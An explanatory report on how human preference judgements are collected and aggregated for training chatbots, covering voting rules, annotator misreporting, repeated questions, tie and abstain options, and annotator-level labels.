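Bradley-Terry scores measure how consistently people choose, and a difference of 1 always means choosing the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Treating that difference as a common unit of how much people care takes a further assumption. Under that assumption, someone who always picks the shorter summary out of habit would count as having a much stronger preference than a nurse who agonises over a dying patient's right to know and favours candour six times in ten. Maskin notes that there is no known experiment for verifying strength of preference. Offering people gambles comes closest, but it measures their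 attitude to risk.

### The dispute over the right rule

The main candidates differ in what they need to know, and they give different results in the two examples.

| Rule | What it needs | Colours | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Share of votes won against each alternative | Red | Medium |
| Maximal lottery | Margin of each majority | Blue | Medium |
| Average score | Differences comparable between people | Not enough information | Short and long tie |
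| Worst-off group | Levels comparable between people | Not enough information | Medium |

Shirali and colleagues favour the average score. They argue that choices reveal only differences between a person's scores, so adding a constant to all of one type's scores shouldn't change a rule's result. Adding a constant doesn't change which option has the highest average, but it can change which option is best for the worst-off group. In the summary example, medium is best for the worst-off because type C gets nothing from the other lengths. If we add 10 to all of type C's scores, everybody still makes the same choices, but types A and B become the worst-off, and an even mixture of short and long summaries gives each of them an average of 2 instead of 1.

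The average also has a drawback: it gives people with extreme preferences more influence. This helps the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous" in other settings.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes learning a separate reward function for each group and training the language model to raise the lowest group's score, based on an egalitarian principle discussed by Sen. This could lead the chatbot to mention the Pell Grant again, if the scores reflect the fact that low-income students are already worse off. The developer must decide which groups to recognise, and a small group could block an answer that everyone else wants. Shirali and colleagues accept that policymakers may have good reason to give disadvantaged people extra weight.

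Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for following majorities by using a maximal lottery. This lottery gives each answer a probability, chosen so that if we draw one answer from it and one from any rival lottery, the expected majority margin never favors the rival. An answer that beats every other head to head, as blue does, gets a probability of 1. In the three-way cycle described earlier, each answer gets one third. Developers can approximate the rule by training a language model to win comparisons against versions of itself.

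Halpern and colleagues report another advantage of the maximal lottery, citing work by Gölz and colleagues on how far a rule can fall short of the best possible average score. When people's choices follow their scores closely, the maximal lottery has the smallest worst-case shortfall of any rule that uses one anonymous comparison per person, and Borda's is at least about twice as large. But on the diagnosis question, where 60 people prefer candour and 40 prefer silence, the maximal lottery selects candour every time. If those 40 hold a firm opposing view, it does even less for them than standard training.

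Borda's defenders value broad acceptability. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours compromises that no group strongly objects to over polarising answers. That is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that gives the same answer to millions of people. Critics reply that the rule rewards blandness. An and Du (2026) suggest in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that if a chatbot feels like "the safe average", this may be partly because of how training combines votes, and not only because of deliberate safety measures. Shirali and colleagues call the medium summary's victory under Borda "mediocrity promotion", although maximal lotteries and the worst-off rule also choose that summary.

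Developers choose among these rules even when they don't intend to. Many projects keep only the majority winner of each pair before training, which replaces Borda with the Copeland rule. Copeland ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, so in the colour example this routine data cleaning changes the winner from red to blue. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows how to choose a rule deliberately by changing the penalty that training minimises, and provides versions of the penalty for several voting rules.

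When a 60–40 vote reflects a mild consensus, the developer's choice of rule matters little, since any sensible rule leads to candour. The dispute over rules is about split populations. When criteria conflict, every rule is limited to the answers in the sample, so none can select a reply that sets out the trade-off if nobody wrote one.

### Reasons to misreport

A voting rule can also give people a reason to lie. In the colour example, the three people who put blue first could claim to rank green above red. Blue would then win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. The other two prefer green to blue, so they can respond by claiming to put green first. Green then wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and red's 2, even though all five people prefer red to green.

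Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences when developers train on pooled comparisons. Asking annotators how strongly they feel would make this worse. In a simple majority vote between two answers, nobody gains by voting against their own preference, but if the form also asks how much people care, anyone who wants to win has a reason to exaggerate. Maskin gives this incentive to exaggerate as one reason to infer strength of preference from rankings instead of asking about it.

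In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) consider strategic voting a less pressing concern in preference training than in elections, because the number of possible answers is vast and the outcome is a scoring rule for future answers instead of a single winner. They think poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are perhaps more common problems. Paid contractors judging thousands of unrelated prompts have little to gain from voting strategically. The risk is greater when feedback comes from users or organisations with a stake in how a chatbot treats a particular subject.

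Strategic voting isn't always harmful, either. *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) simulated elections under the Borda count and found that total welfare was higher when people voted strategically than when they voted sincerely.

A developer who worries about misreporting can look for a strategyproof method, in which nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines this for annotators who label comparisons, and also defines a looser version that allows a small gain. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes one approximately strategyproof method, which takes a median of models fitted to the labels. A median limits the benefit of exaggeration because it doesn't change when an extreme value moves further out.

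The same work's main example of a fully strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which draws one annotator at random for each answer and follows that person's preference. Lying can't help, because a person's report matters only when they are drawn, and the system then follows what they reported. On the diagnosis question, this rule would recommend candour 60% of the time and silence 40%. If the population is split, each side would get its share of the answers, but if everyone mildly favours candour, four users in ten would receive advice that nobody prefers on average.

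## Asking the same person twice

Someone with a firm view on the diagnosis question would give the same answer next week, while someone who leans only slightly towards candour might not. A developer can therefore tell a split population from a mild consensus by giving the same annotators some of the comparisons again. The repeats should come after a delay, unmarked and mixed in with new questions. The order of the two responses should be reshuffled, because otherwise an annotator who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent. The developer then compares how often annotators disagree with each other with how often they change their own answers.

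Researchers seldom ask the same person twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, of which only 56 reported how consistently annotators repeated their own judgements. A basic check adds little work. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) showed ten people 1,800 scenes each to build *RobotEQ 3.0*, a collection of people's preferences about how robots should behave. They repeated 20 of the scenes unannounced, which added about 1% to the work.

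### The gap between the two rates

If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as −1, the product of two votes is 1 when they match and −1 when they differ. If a fraction D of pairs differ, the average product is 1 − 2D.

Take two different people first. Neither one's vote carries information about the other's, so the average product is the net lean times itself:

1 − 2 × (disagreement between people) = μ²

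Now take one person with lean m and ask twice. The average product is m² for that person, and across the population m² averages μ² + τ, because τ is the variance of people's leans:

1 − 2 × (self-contradiction) = μ² + τ

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the identity that Saravanan and colleagues prove:

(disagreement between people) − (self-contradiction) = τ/2

The derivation assumes that a person's first answer doesn't influence the second, and that their probability of giving each answer doesn't change in between.

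On the diagnosis question, two randomly chosen votes differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, whatever causes the split between candour and silence. But how often the same person gives different answers when asked twice does depend on the cause.

| What lies behind the 60% | Two people disagree | One person contradicts themselves | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consensus | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| Split population | 48% | 0% | 0.96 |
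| Forced guess (80 of 100 people) | 48% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Conflict between criteria | 48% | 48% | 0 |

With forced guesses, the 20 people who favour candour never contradict themselves and the other 80 do half the time, so the overall rate of contradiction is 40%. For the last row, we assume as before that everyone is torn and chooses A 60% of the time.

Repeating the question easily identifies the split population but does much less to separate the other three. The forced guessers' rate of self-contradiction is only eight points from that of a mild consensus, and a population with no undecided people can produce the same 40% rate. Suppose half the annotators choose candour 80% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. The vote is again 60–40, and self-contradiction averages 40%. Only a form that lets people decline to choose would distinguish this population from the forced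 guessers.

### How many repeats it takes

Suppose a developer decides to treat a question as split when τ is above 0.15, and as undecided when the undecided share α is above 0.15. The difficulty of sorting a question correctly depends on its margin, the distance between the true value and the cut-off. If τ is really 0.02, the margin is 0.13. For a single question and a 5% chance of error, the guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove asks for

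repeat pairs: (32 / 0.13²) × ln(6 / 0.05) ≈ 9,100

single labels: (128 / 0.13²) × ln(6 / 0.05) ≈ 36,000

It also requires about 570 labels from a form with a "neither" button. Collecting 9,100 repeats of one question about a dying parent is impractical.

Their simulation used far less. Besides the 512 single labels mentioned earlier, each of its 360 questions had between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and as many labels from a form with a "neither" button. The researchers plot the accuracy without stating a figure, but their settings imply that the rule classifies about 94% of questions correctly with 64 repeat pairs. It correctly classifies nearly all the questions with many undecided people and about 96% of those with a lot of stable disagreement. It does worst on questions with little of either, misclassifying about 15% of them as split. Even with 64 repeat pairs, the estimate of τ has a standard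 error of about 0.12, almost as large as the margin.

The guarantee is conservative partly because it requires each estimate to fall within half the margin of the truth, although any error smaller than the full margin would leave the estimate on the right side of the cut-off. Required sample size grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving that error makes the required sample four times larger. The proof also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray for any data in a fixed range, however unfavourable. It then adds up the chances of several separate errors, including errors that would push an estimate further from the cut-off. A normal approximation suggests that, with 512 single labels, about 170 repeat pairs would be enough for a 5% error rate when μ is 0.2 and τ is 0.02.

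A dataset with three to five labels per question falls far short of even 170. With so few labels, the obvious calculation, which squares the average vote, also overstates μ² and so underestimates τ. On a 60–40 question, the estimate of τ is too low by an average of 0.19 with five labels and 0.32 with three. Comparing every pair of different annotators and counting the disagreements avoids this bias, but the result is still very noisy for any one question.

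One remedy is to pool similar questions. If a developer has 200 questions about breaking bad news and repeats each with one annotator, the 200 repeats estimate the average τ with a standard error of about 0.07, not counting uncertainty about the disagreement between people. The developer has to measure that disagreement from different people's votes on each question, then average it across questions. Pooling also hides variation among the questions. An average τ of 0.48 could mean that every question is moderately divisive, or that half of them split people into firm camps and the other half don't divide them at all.

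The other remedy is to repeat only contested questions. A 95–5 vote leaves little room for stable disagreement, so repeating that question adds little. But choosing questions because their votes were close distorts the comparison. When five votes split 3–2, six of the ten pairs disagree, a rate of 60%, even though the long-run rate for a two-way vote cannot exceed 50%. The developer should therefore measure disagreement between people on fresh votes, such as the answers different people give in the second round.

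### How consistent people are

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the largest of the recent tests, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

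Participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the scenario. The self-contradiction rate in the identity is higher because it measures how often two answers from the same person differ. Someone who departs from their usual answer 6% of the time gives two different answers on 11% of pairs of occasions, and someone who departs from it 20% of the time does so on 32%.

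Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly balanced. Those who took more features into account contradicted themselves more, and so did those who decided more slowly, though that tendency was weaker. These results fit the example of the nurse and the diagnosis, in which she contradicts herself because she takes both honesty and kindness seriously, and they are hard to explain by carelessness alone.

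There is much less evidence for chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people re-judged 75 pairs of answers to their own questions after three days, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The form offered "about the same" as an option, so some of the other 32% may be changes to a tie rather than to the opposite answer. With 75 judgements, the 68% is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction, and by more if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. The researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences because they found the slight ones too unreliable.

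The identity only works when both agreement rates come from the same comparisons, and published rates of agreement between annotators come from different questions than this figure. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, more often than these ten people agreed with themselves. Putting the two figures into the identity gives a τ of −0.1, which is impossible for a variance. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports 59% agreement between people on another set of chatbot answers, which would give a τ of 0.18. The three-day retest can't supply a rate of agreement between people, because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

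Consistency also depends on what people are judging. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. The ratings seem to have measured how similar two responses were, which is probably easier to judge consistently than which one is better.

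### Why people contradict themselves

People who contradict themselves may have no opinion, may form a new one each time they are asked, or may have changed their minds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws the first two explanations from survey research and psychology.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers months earlier. On a two-button form, a non-attitude is what this report calls a forced guess.

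A constructed preference is one a person assembles on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A nurse may choose candour just after reading about patients' rights, but silence after a shift spent with frightened families. Both answers reflect things she cares about. If she would choose candour in 75% of such situations, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is a measurable weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, because a developer can learn nothing from them.

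In the existing PRISM dataset, researchers found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 136 of them (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model. The same person might see such a reply as balanced at one time and evasive at another.

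Forty-four of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of those as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These numbers don't show how common either is, because the sample contained only people who had already contradicted themselves. The classification also depended heavily on the topic, since the researchers counted every inconsistency about generic content, such as a greeting, as a non-attitude. A rating can also change when the preference doesn't. The person who gave 87 and then 54 might have preferred that reply to an alternative both times.

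PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, gives a higher rate of inconsistency, but it contains only seven pairs of similar prompts and no exact repeats. Across those pairs, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases, or 36%. Some difference was to be expected, because in four of the pairs the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. The other three pairs differed only in wording, so they are a better test. In these, the two ratings were more than 15 points apart in 29% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and rated a reworded version at zero.

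A developer might respond by discarding inconsistent annotators, but that would change the verdicts as well as reduce the noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since someone whose ratings are all close to 100 has little room to vary. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. On the diagnosis question, filtering would remove the nurse who is torn and keep anyone who always picks the longer answer.

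Real changes of mind need separate treatment. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each participant's choices in each session, and found that the models for two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers deserve more weight, or getting tired, in which case the earlier ones do. The researchers conclude that one can't tell which happened for a given person from choices alone, even over several sessions.

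### When repeats mislead

Memory makes people look too consistent. If half the annotators in a mild consensus remember their first answer and repeat it, self-contradiction falls from 48% to 24%, and the identity gives a τ of 0.48 when the true value is 0. The developer then sees a substantial split where there is none. Keswani and colleagues tried to prevent this by shuffling the order of the features and which side each patient appeared on, but they didn't measure how much participants remembered. A distinctive question about a dying parent is probably easier to remember than one of 60 tables of patient data.

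A longer delay reduces the risk from memory but gives people more time to change their minds, which increases self-contradiction. If 10 people in the split population switch sides between rounds, five in each direction, the vote stays at 60–40 but self-contradiction rises from 0% to 10%. The estimate of τ drops from 0.96 to 0.76, although the population is as firmly divided as before. A third or fourth round would help, because someone who has changed their mind tends to answer A, A, B, B, while someone who is guessing keeps switching back and forth.

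Fatigue can bias the estimate in either direction. Tired annotators who click at random contradict themselves more, which makes disagreement look less stable than it is. Those who judge by a single feature to save effort, such as the length of an answer, become more consistent, which makes disagreement look more stable than it is. Short sessions help, and so does placing the repeats at the same point in each session, so that people are about equally tired both times.

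Annotators' understanding of the task can also change between rounds. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for how subjective the writing was. Their first scores had been only weakly correlated with each other. Their second scores had a correlation of 0.678, and the two agreed with each other more closely than either did with their own earlier scores. Whatever the cause, the second round was not the kind of repeat that the identity requires. A developer can check for this by comparing how much annotators disagree with each other in each round. A sharp fall suggests that they have converged on a new reading of the instructions.

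Finally, many people don't come back for later sessions. Of the 1,410 people in the kidney study, 1,227 passed every attention check, but only 404 of them completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who return may be more patient or more interested than those who leave, so their consistency may not be typical of the annotators who produced the rest of the data.

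## Letting people say "both", "neither" or "I cannot choose"

Repeating a question only works if people come back, and many don't. Changing the buttons on the form requires only one visit from each person, and it can show how many of the 60 votes for candour came from people with no preference, which repeating the question can't. An and Du call such choices "ballot design", a term that also covers the instructions and the set of answers offered.

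### What each format records

| Format | What it adds | What it still merges | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Nothing (the baseline) | All four explanations of a 60–40 vote | None |
| Choice with a tie | How often people see no winner | Equally good, equally bad and, for many people, impossible to compare | One more button |
| Strength of preference | How far each person leans | A mild preference and a close call between strong reasons | A finer judgement on each pair |
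| Accept or reject each answer | Whether both answers will do, or neither | Which of two acceptable answers is better | One judgement per answer |
| Abstention | The undecided share, α | All the reasons for not choosing | One more button, and fewer votes for A or B |
| Ranking of three or more | The order of all the answers and, under some assumptions, hidden groups | Whether even the top answer is any good | More to read |

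Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer only partly clarifies a 60–40 vote, because "slightly better" is ambiguous. Someone who hardly cares about the diagnosis question might choose it, and so might the nurse who is torn between honesty and kindness. It is still a useful warning, because people in the three-day retest described earlier were less likely to repeat a slight preference than a strong one.

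### Counting the undecided

Suppose the form for the diagnosis question has a third button, "no preference", and people press it whenever that is true. The share who press it is then α, by definition. Saravanan and colleagues show that the three shares also give the net lean:

share choosing A = (1 − α + μ)/2

share choosing B = (1 − α − μ)/2

share choosing neither = α

Subtracting the second line from the first gives μ. In the forced-guess population, 20 people choose candour, nobody chooses silence and 80 press the new button, so α is 0.8 and μ is 0.2. About 100 responses are enough to estimate α to within 10 percentage points.

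The button also removes the need to assume that undecided people toss a fair coin. In the earlier worst case, all 60 votes for candour came from people with no preference. The result is now 0 for candour, 40 for silence and 60 undecided, which gives a net lean of −0.4.

Stable disagreement, τ, remains unknown even with these options. If nobody abstains, a population in which everyone leans slightly the same way can still look the same as one split between firm opposing views. Telling them apart requires asking each person the same question more than once.

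All this depends on people pressing the "no preference" button when they should. An annotator who wants to seem helpful may pick a reply anyway, and one in a hurry may press the button to avoid reading two long replies. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, where neither problem arises.

### One button, several reasons

Three annotators might press "no preference" on the diagnosis question for different reasons. One finds the two replies equally helpful. Another thinks a chatbot shouldn't advise on this and refuses to judge. The nurse sees a strong case for each reply and can't weigh them against each other. Saravanan and colleagues model all three as the same response, and caution against reading every such response as an inability to compare.

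What the chatbot should do depends on which it was, and an objection to the advice itself means that neither reply is right. It would therefore be a poor design to give all three reasons one button. A better form might offer:

- Both are equally good
- Neither is acceptable
- Each is better in a different way
- I need to know more about the situation
- I would rather not judge this

Parts of this list have precedents. The 2017 video experiments had separate buttons for "equally good" and "unable to compare", and CoVal, a more recent preference dataset, has an "unacceptable" flag. A developer can also check a claimed tie by slightly improving one answer. Someone who found the two equal should then prefer the improved one, but someone who is torn may still be unable to choose.

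We don't know whether people would use five such buttons consistently, and experience with a single tie button is discouraging. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to compare pairs of paintings and choose "A wins", "tie" or "B wins". Each made about 3,000 judgements. One expert's tie rate was 0%, while another's was 25.7%, or nearly 800 ties. Some of this gap may come from the paintings, since the experts were split into three panels of five and each panel judged a different category. But a gap that large probably also reflects how willing each expert was to call a tie.

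The same experts saw 30 of their pairs twice, with at least ten other pairs in between, and gave matching answers 78% to 93% of the time. Those rates combine all three buttons, so they don't show how stable the ties were. A developer who adds buttons should define each one with an example, then repeat some pairs to see whether people press the same button again. Comparing α across questions that the same people judged is also safer than treating any single value as a fact about the question.

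### When more than one answer will do

Even if all 100 annotators would be content with either reply about the parent, a form that asks which is better still produces a winner and a loser. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Hidden Consensus* by asking Malaysians to judge each answer separately.

The researchers took recurring topics from Malaysian online discussion, including religion, language and working life, and used a language model to turn them into prompts. Three models each wrote one answer to every prompt. The final sample had 20 participants from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous backgrounds. For each of the 107 prompts in the final dataset, three randomly assigned participants marked every answer as acceptable or not in the Malaysian context, with a brief reason. They could accept any number of answers, including none.

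On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more judges. Choosing one winner on those prompts would have discarded an answer that most judges accepted. For example, on a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three judges accepted an answer giving practical advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations. Individual judges accepted more than one answer in 225 of 321 cases.

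Picking winners also changed which model looked best. The third model's answers won on 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. The first model's answers won on 57 and had majority support on 79. Part of the first model's lead may be arbitrary, because two or more answers tied for first place on 44 prompts and some rule had to break the tie.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural pluralism than it looks, because people who accept most answers, for whatever reason, would produce a similar result. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each judgement were independent and had a 65% chance of acceptance, at least two of an answer's three judges would accept it 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such answers. The written reasons are better evidence that some discarded answers reflected a coherent local viewpoint, but the published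 cases are only examples and don't show how often this happened.

Three judges are also too few to establish what most people accept. At least two of three judges would accept an answer 35% of the time even if only 40% of the population found it acceptable. When Chua and colleagues required all three judges to agree, the share of prompts with several accepted answers fell to 21%, compared with 18% under the same random calculation. They present the work as a diagnostic study, not an estimate for Malaysia. They argue that 79% is probably too low because random assignment gave some prompts to people outside the community concerned, but outsiders could just as easily be more lenient.

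Two acceptable answers may not be equally good. A participant can accept both and still clearly prefer one, in which case training a chatbot to give the preferred answer may do no harm. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and one could in principle give both answers high scores. The finding matters most to developers who keep only the winning answer, and to anyone who assumes that the losing answer was bad.

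### Comparing or rating

Judging answers one at a time has its own weakness, because people differ in how generous they are. The strictest participant in the Malaysian study accepted an average of 1.33 answers out of three, and the most lenient accepted 2.69. A strict person and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is better.

Zhao and colleagues measured this advantage by having their experts rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compare pairs of the same paintings. The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Agreement between experts, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.697 for the ratings and 0.795 for the comparisons. The researchers report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of judgements, but the comparisons always came second, so familiarity with the paintings may have helped.

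The comparisons took about 108 expert-hours and the ratings about 7, mostly because there were many more pairs than paintings. Fifty paintings in a category make 1,225 possible pairs, and the experts judged 612 of them. Dividing the hours by the number of screens gives about 42 seconds per comparison and 34 seconds per rating. The difference in total time would be much smaller for a developer with only two answers per prompt.

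A good format should remove differences in raters' generosity but still show real disagreement about candour, so higher agreement isn't always what a developer wants. Comparisons also leave out whether either option is any good. Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods, taking the order of the paintings mainly from the comparisons and using the ratings with the least disagreement to fix the scale. For chatbot answers, a simple equivalent is to ask which reply is better and then whether each is acceptable. That would show whether a 60–40 vote was between two acceptable replies or two bad ones.

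### Choosing the best of three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that when each person makes a single choice between two answers, even an unlimited number of people may not be enough to identify groups with different preferences. If each person instead picks the best of three answers, without ranking the other two, one choice per person is enough under certain conditions. The "ternary preferences" in the paper's subtitle are these choices among three answers, not choices between A, B and a tie.

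The proof for pairs uses two equally large groups with exactly opposite tastes. If one group prefers A with probability p, the other prefers it with probability 1 − p, and the average is always 50%. To see how a third answer helps, add a reply to the diagnosis question that first asks what the parent would want, and give the groups these scores:

| | Candour | Ask first | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
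| Group 1's score | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Group 2's score | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of choices from all three | 44% | 12% | 44% |

Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everybody were indifferent. But indifferent people choosing from all three replies would pick each a third of the time, whereas here few people pick "ask first" because it is neither group's favourite. Identical people who dislike "ask first" could not produce this pattern either, because under the Bradley-Terry model they would prefer candour to it in 79% of direct comparisons, not 50%.

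That last step and the general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, both rely on a formula for how people choose. The theorem assumes that a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that people differ only in their weights. It also requires that the answers vary enough in those features and that the answers a person sees are unrelated to that person's weights. Without a formula of this kind, identical people could choose 50–50 in every pair and 44–12–44 among three, in which case the inferred groups would not exist.

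The example for pairs works only because the two groups are exact opposites of equal size. If one group were slightly larger, the votes would no longer all be 50–50. The example is therefore one of the exceptions to the earlier finding that pairs among five answers almost always determine two groups' scores. Many varied two-way choices from the same identified person would also reveal that person's weights, but the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has very many features.

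Chidambaram and colleagues compared the formats on simulated users. Each user had one of three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made one choice. For the opposed personalities, the best-matching models predicted preferences correctly 58% of the time after training on three-way choices, against 52% and 55% after training on pairs. For the third personality, three-way choices did slightly worse, at 63% against 65%. Models trained on more data, with every user's personality known, reached 71% to 77%. The extra answer therefore helped where the theory predicted, but not by much.

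Raters have to read one more answer, which matters when answers are long. Some developers, including OpenAI with InstructGPT, have already asked raters to do this extra reading by collecting rankings, and they can keep each ranking whole instead of splitting it into unlinked pairs.

### Training on ties

Collecting richer responses doesn't help if the developer drops them before training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models discarded pairs of similar answers. In the forced-guess population, discarding the 80 undecided responses leaves a 20–0 vote for candour. A weak preference then looks unanimous, just as it does when a developer keeps only the majority winner. Counting each undecided response as half a vote for each answer restores the 60–40 result and the score difference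 of 0.405, but the result no longer shows that anyone was undecided.

Chen and colleagues instead use formulas that include ties. One, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, assumes that people name a winner only when the difference between the answers passes a threshold, θ:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ + d))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set θ to ln 3 (about 1.1), so that two answers with equal scores tie half the time. Fitting this formula to 20 votes for candour, none for silence and 80 ties gives a score difference of about 0.44. Every tie pulls the two scores closer together. Chen and colleagues also tested Davidson's 1970 formula, in which the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning.

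In experiments on translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimization made the models worse. Models trained with either of the new formulas performed about as well as those trained only on clear preferences, and stayed closer to their starting point. They were also better at recognising ties. At one setting, a model trained with the Rao-Kupper formula correctly identified 72% of tied translation pairs it hadn't seen, compared with 33% for a model given ordinary training on clear preferences alone.

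*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar threshold to train two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, and reports better predictions of preferences than with ordinary training. The method also did better on data without ties, perhaps because the threshold makes training less sensitive to noisy labels.

Raheja and Pochhi describe training methods for two other formats. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels, so it suits accept-or-reject data. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices among the remaining answers.

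Both sets of experiments used automatic scores to identify ties, rather than asking people to mark them. Chen and colleagues used translations with nearly equal automatic quality scores, and summaries that an earlier model scored almost the same. Guo and colleagues used answers to which GPT-4 had given equal scores. The experiments therefore support the methods for ties in the narrow sense of equal quality. If a developer also codes "I cannot choose" as a tie, training will pull the scores for candour and silence together, as if the nurse didn't mind which reply the user gets.

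## Recording who disagrees and why

Whatever answers a form offers, a developer learns more by also recording who chose each one. Preference datasets often omit this information, as did older work in natural language processing. Researchers in that field have debated for about a decade how to handle disagreement among annotators, and much of what they found applies to the 60–40 vote on the diagnosis question.

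### From one gold label to all of them

For a long time, researchers usually collected several labels for each text, merged them into one "gold" label and treated that as the truth. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces the statistical form of this idea to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that every item has one hidden true label, and estimates that label together with each annotator's error rates. An annotator who keeps differing from the rest is therefore rated as unreliable.

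In 2015, Aroyo and Welty questioned whether crowdsourced labels have a single truth behind them. In 2021, Basile and colleagues argued that disagreement can come from the annotator, the text or the context, and that tests of a model should reflect it. That same year, Uma and colleagues reviewed ways of learning from conflicting labels, though mostly on tasks with fairly objective answers, such as identifying parts of speech. This work led to perspectivism, the view that annotators' differing labels are data to keep rather than errors to average away. Perspectivism requires "disaggregated" labels, which Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) define in *Perspectives in Play* as labels that keep each annotator's input instead of collapsing it into a majority vote.

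Perspectivists object that merging labels discards information before anyone has looked at it, though they don't have to believe that every label is right. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When the task was to spot disgust in short texts, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3. Agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative. The researchers accept that some of these annotators may have been careless or misunderstood the task, but carelessness seems unlikely to explain low agreement among about a third of them.

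### What an annotator number adds

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four ways to release the same judgements. A dataset can contain the winning label alone, the share of votes for each label, each person's labels under an anonymous number, or those numbered labels plus background information such as age and politics. Releasing numbered labels instead of vote shares should take little extra work, since whoever pays the annotators already has to know who labelled what. It also lets readers see which labels came from the same person, which they can't work out from any number of vote shares.

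Suppose the same 100 annotators judge a second question, in which a user asks whether to tell a friend that her first novel is dull. One reply again recommends candour and the other recommends silence, and the vote is again 60–40 for candour. Here are two ways this could happen:

| | Candour both times | Candour to the parent only | Candour to the friend only | Silence both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
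| One bloc | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| No connection | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |

The two rows have identical vote shares. In the first row, 40 people chose silence both times. In the second, knowing how someone answered one question doesn't help predict how they answered the other. A chatbot that follows the majority on both questions goes against 40 people twice in the first row, but only 16 in the second.

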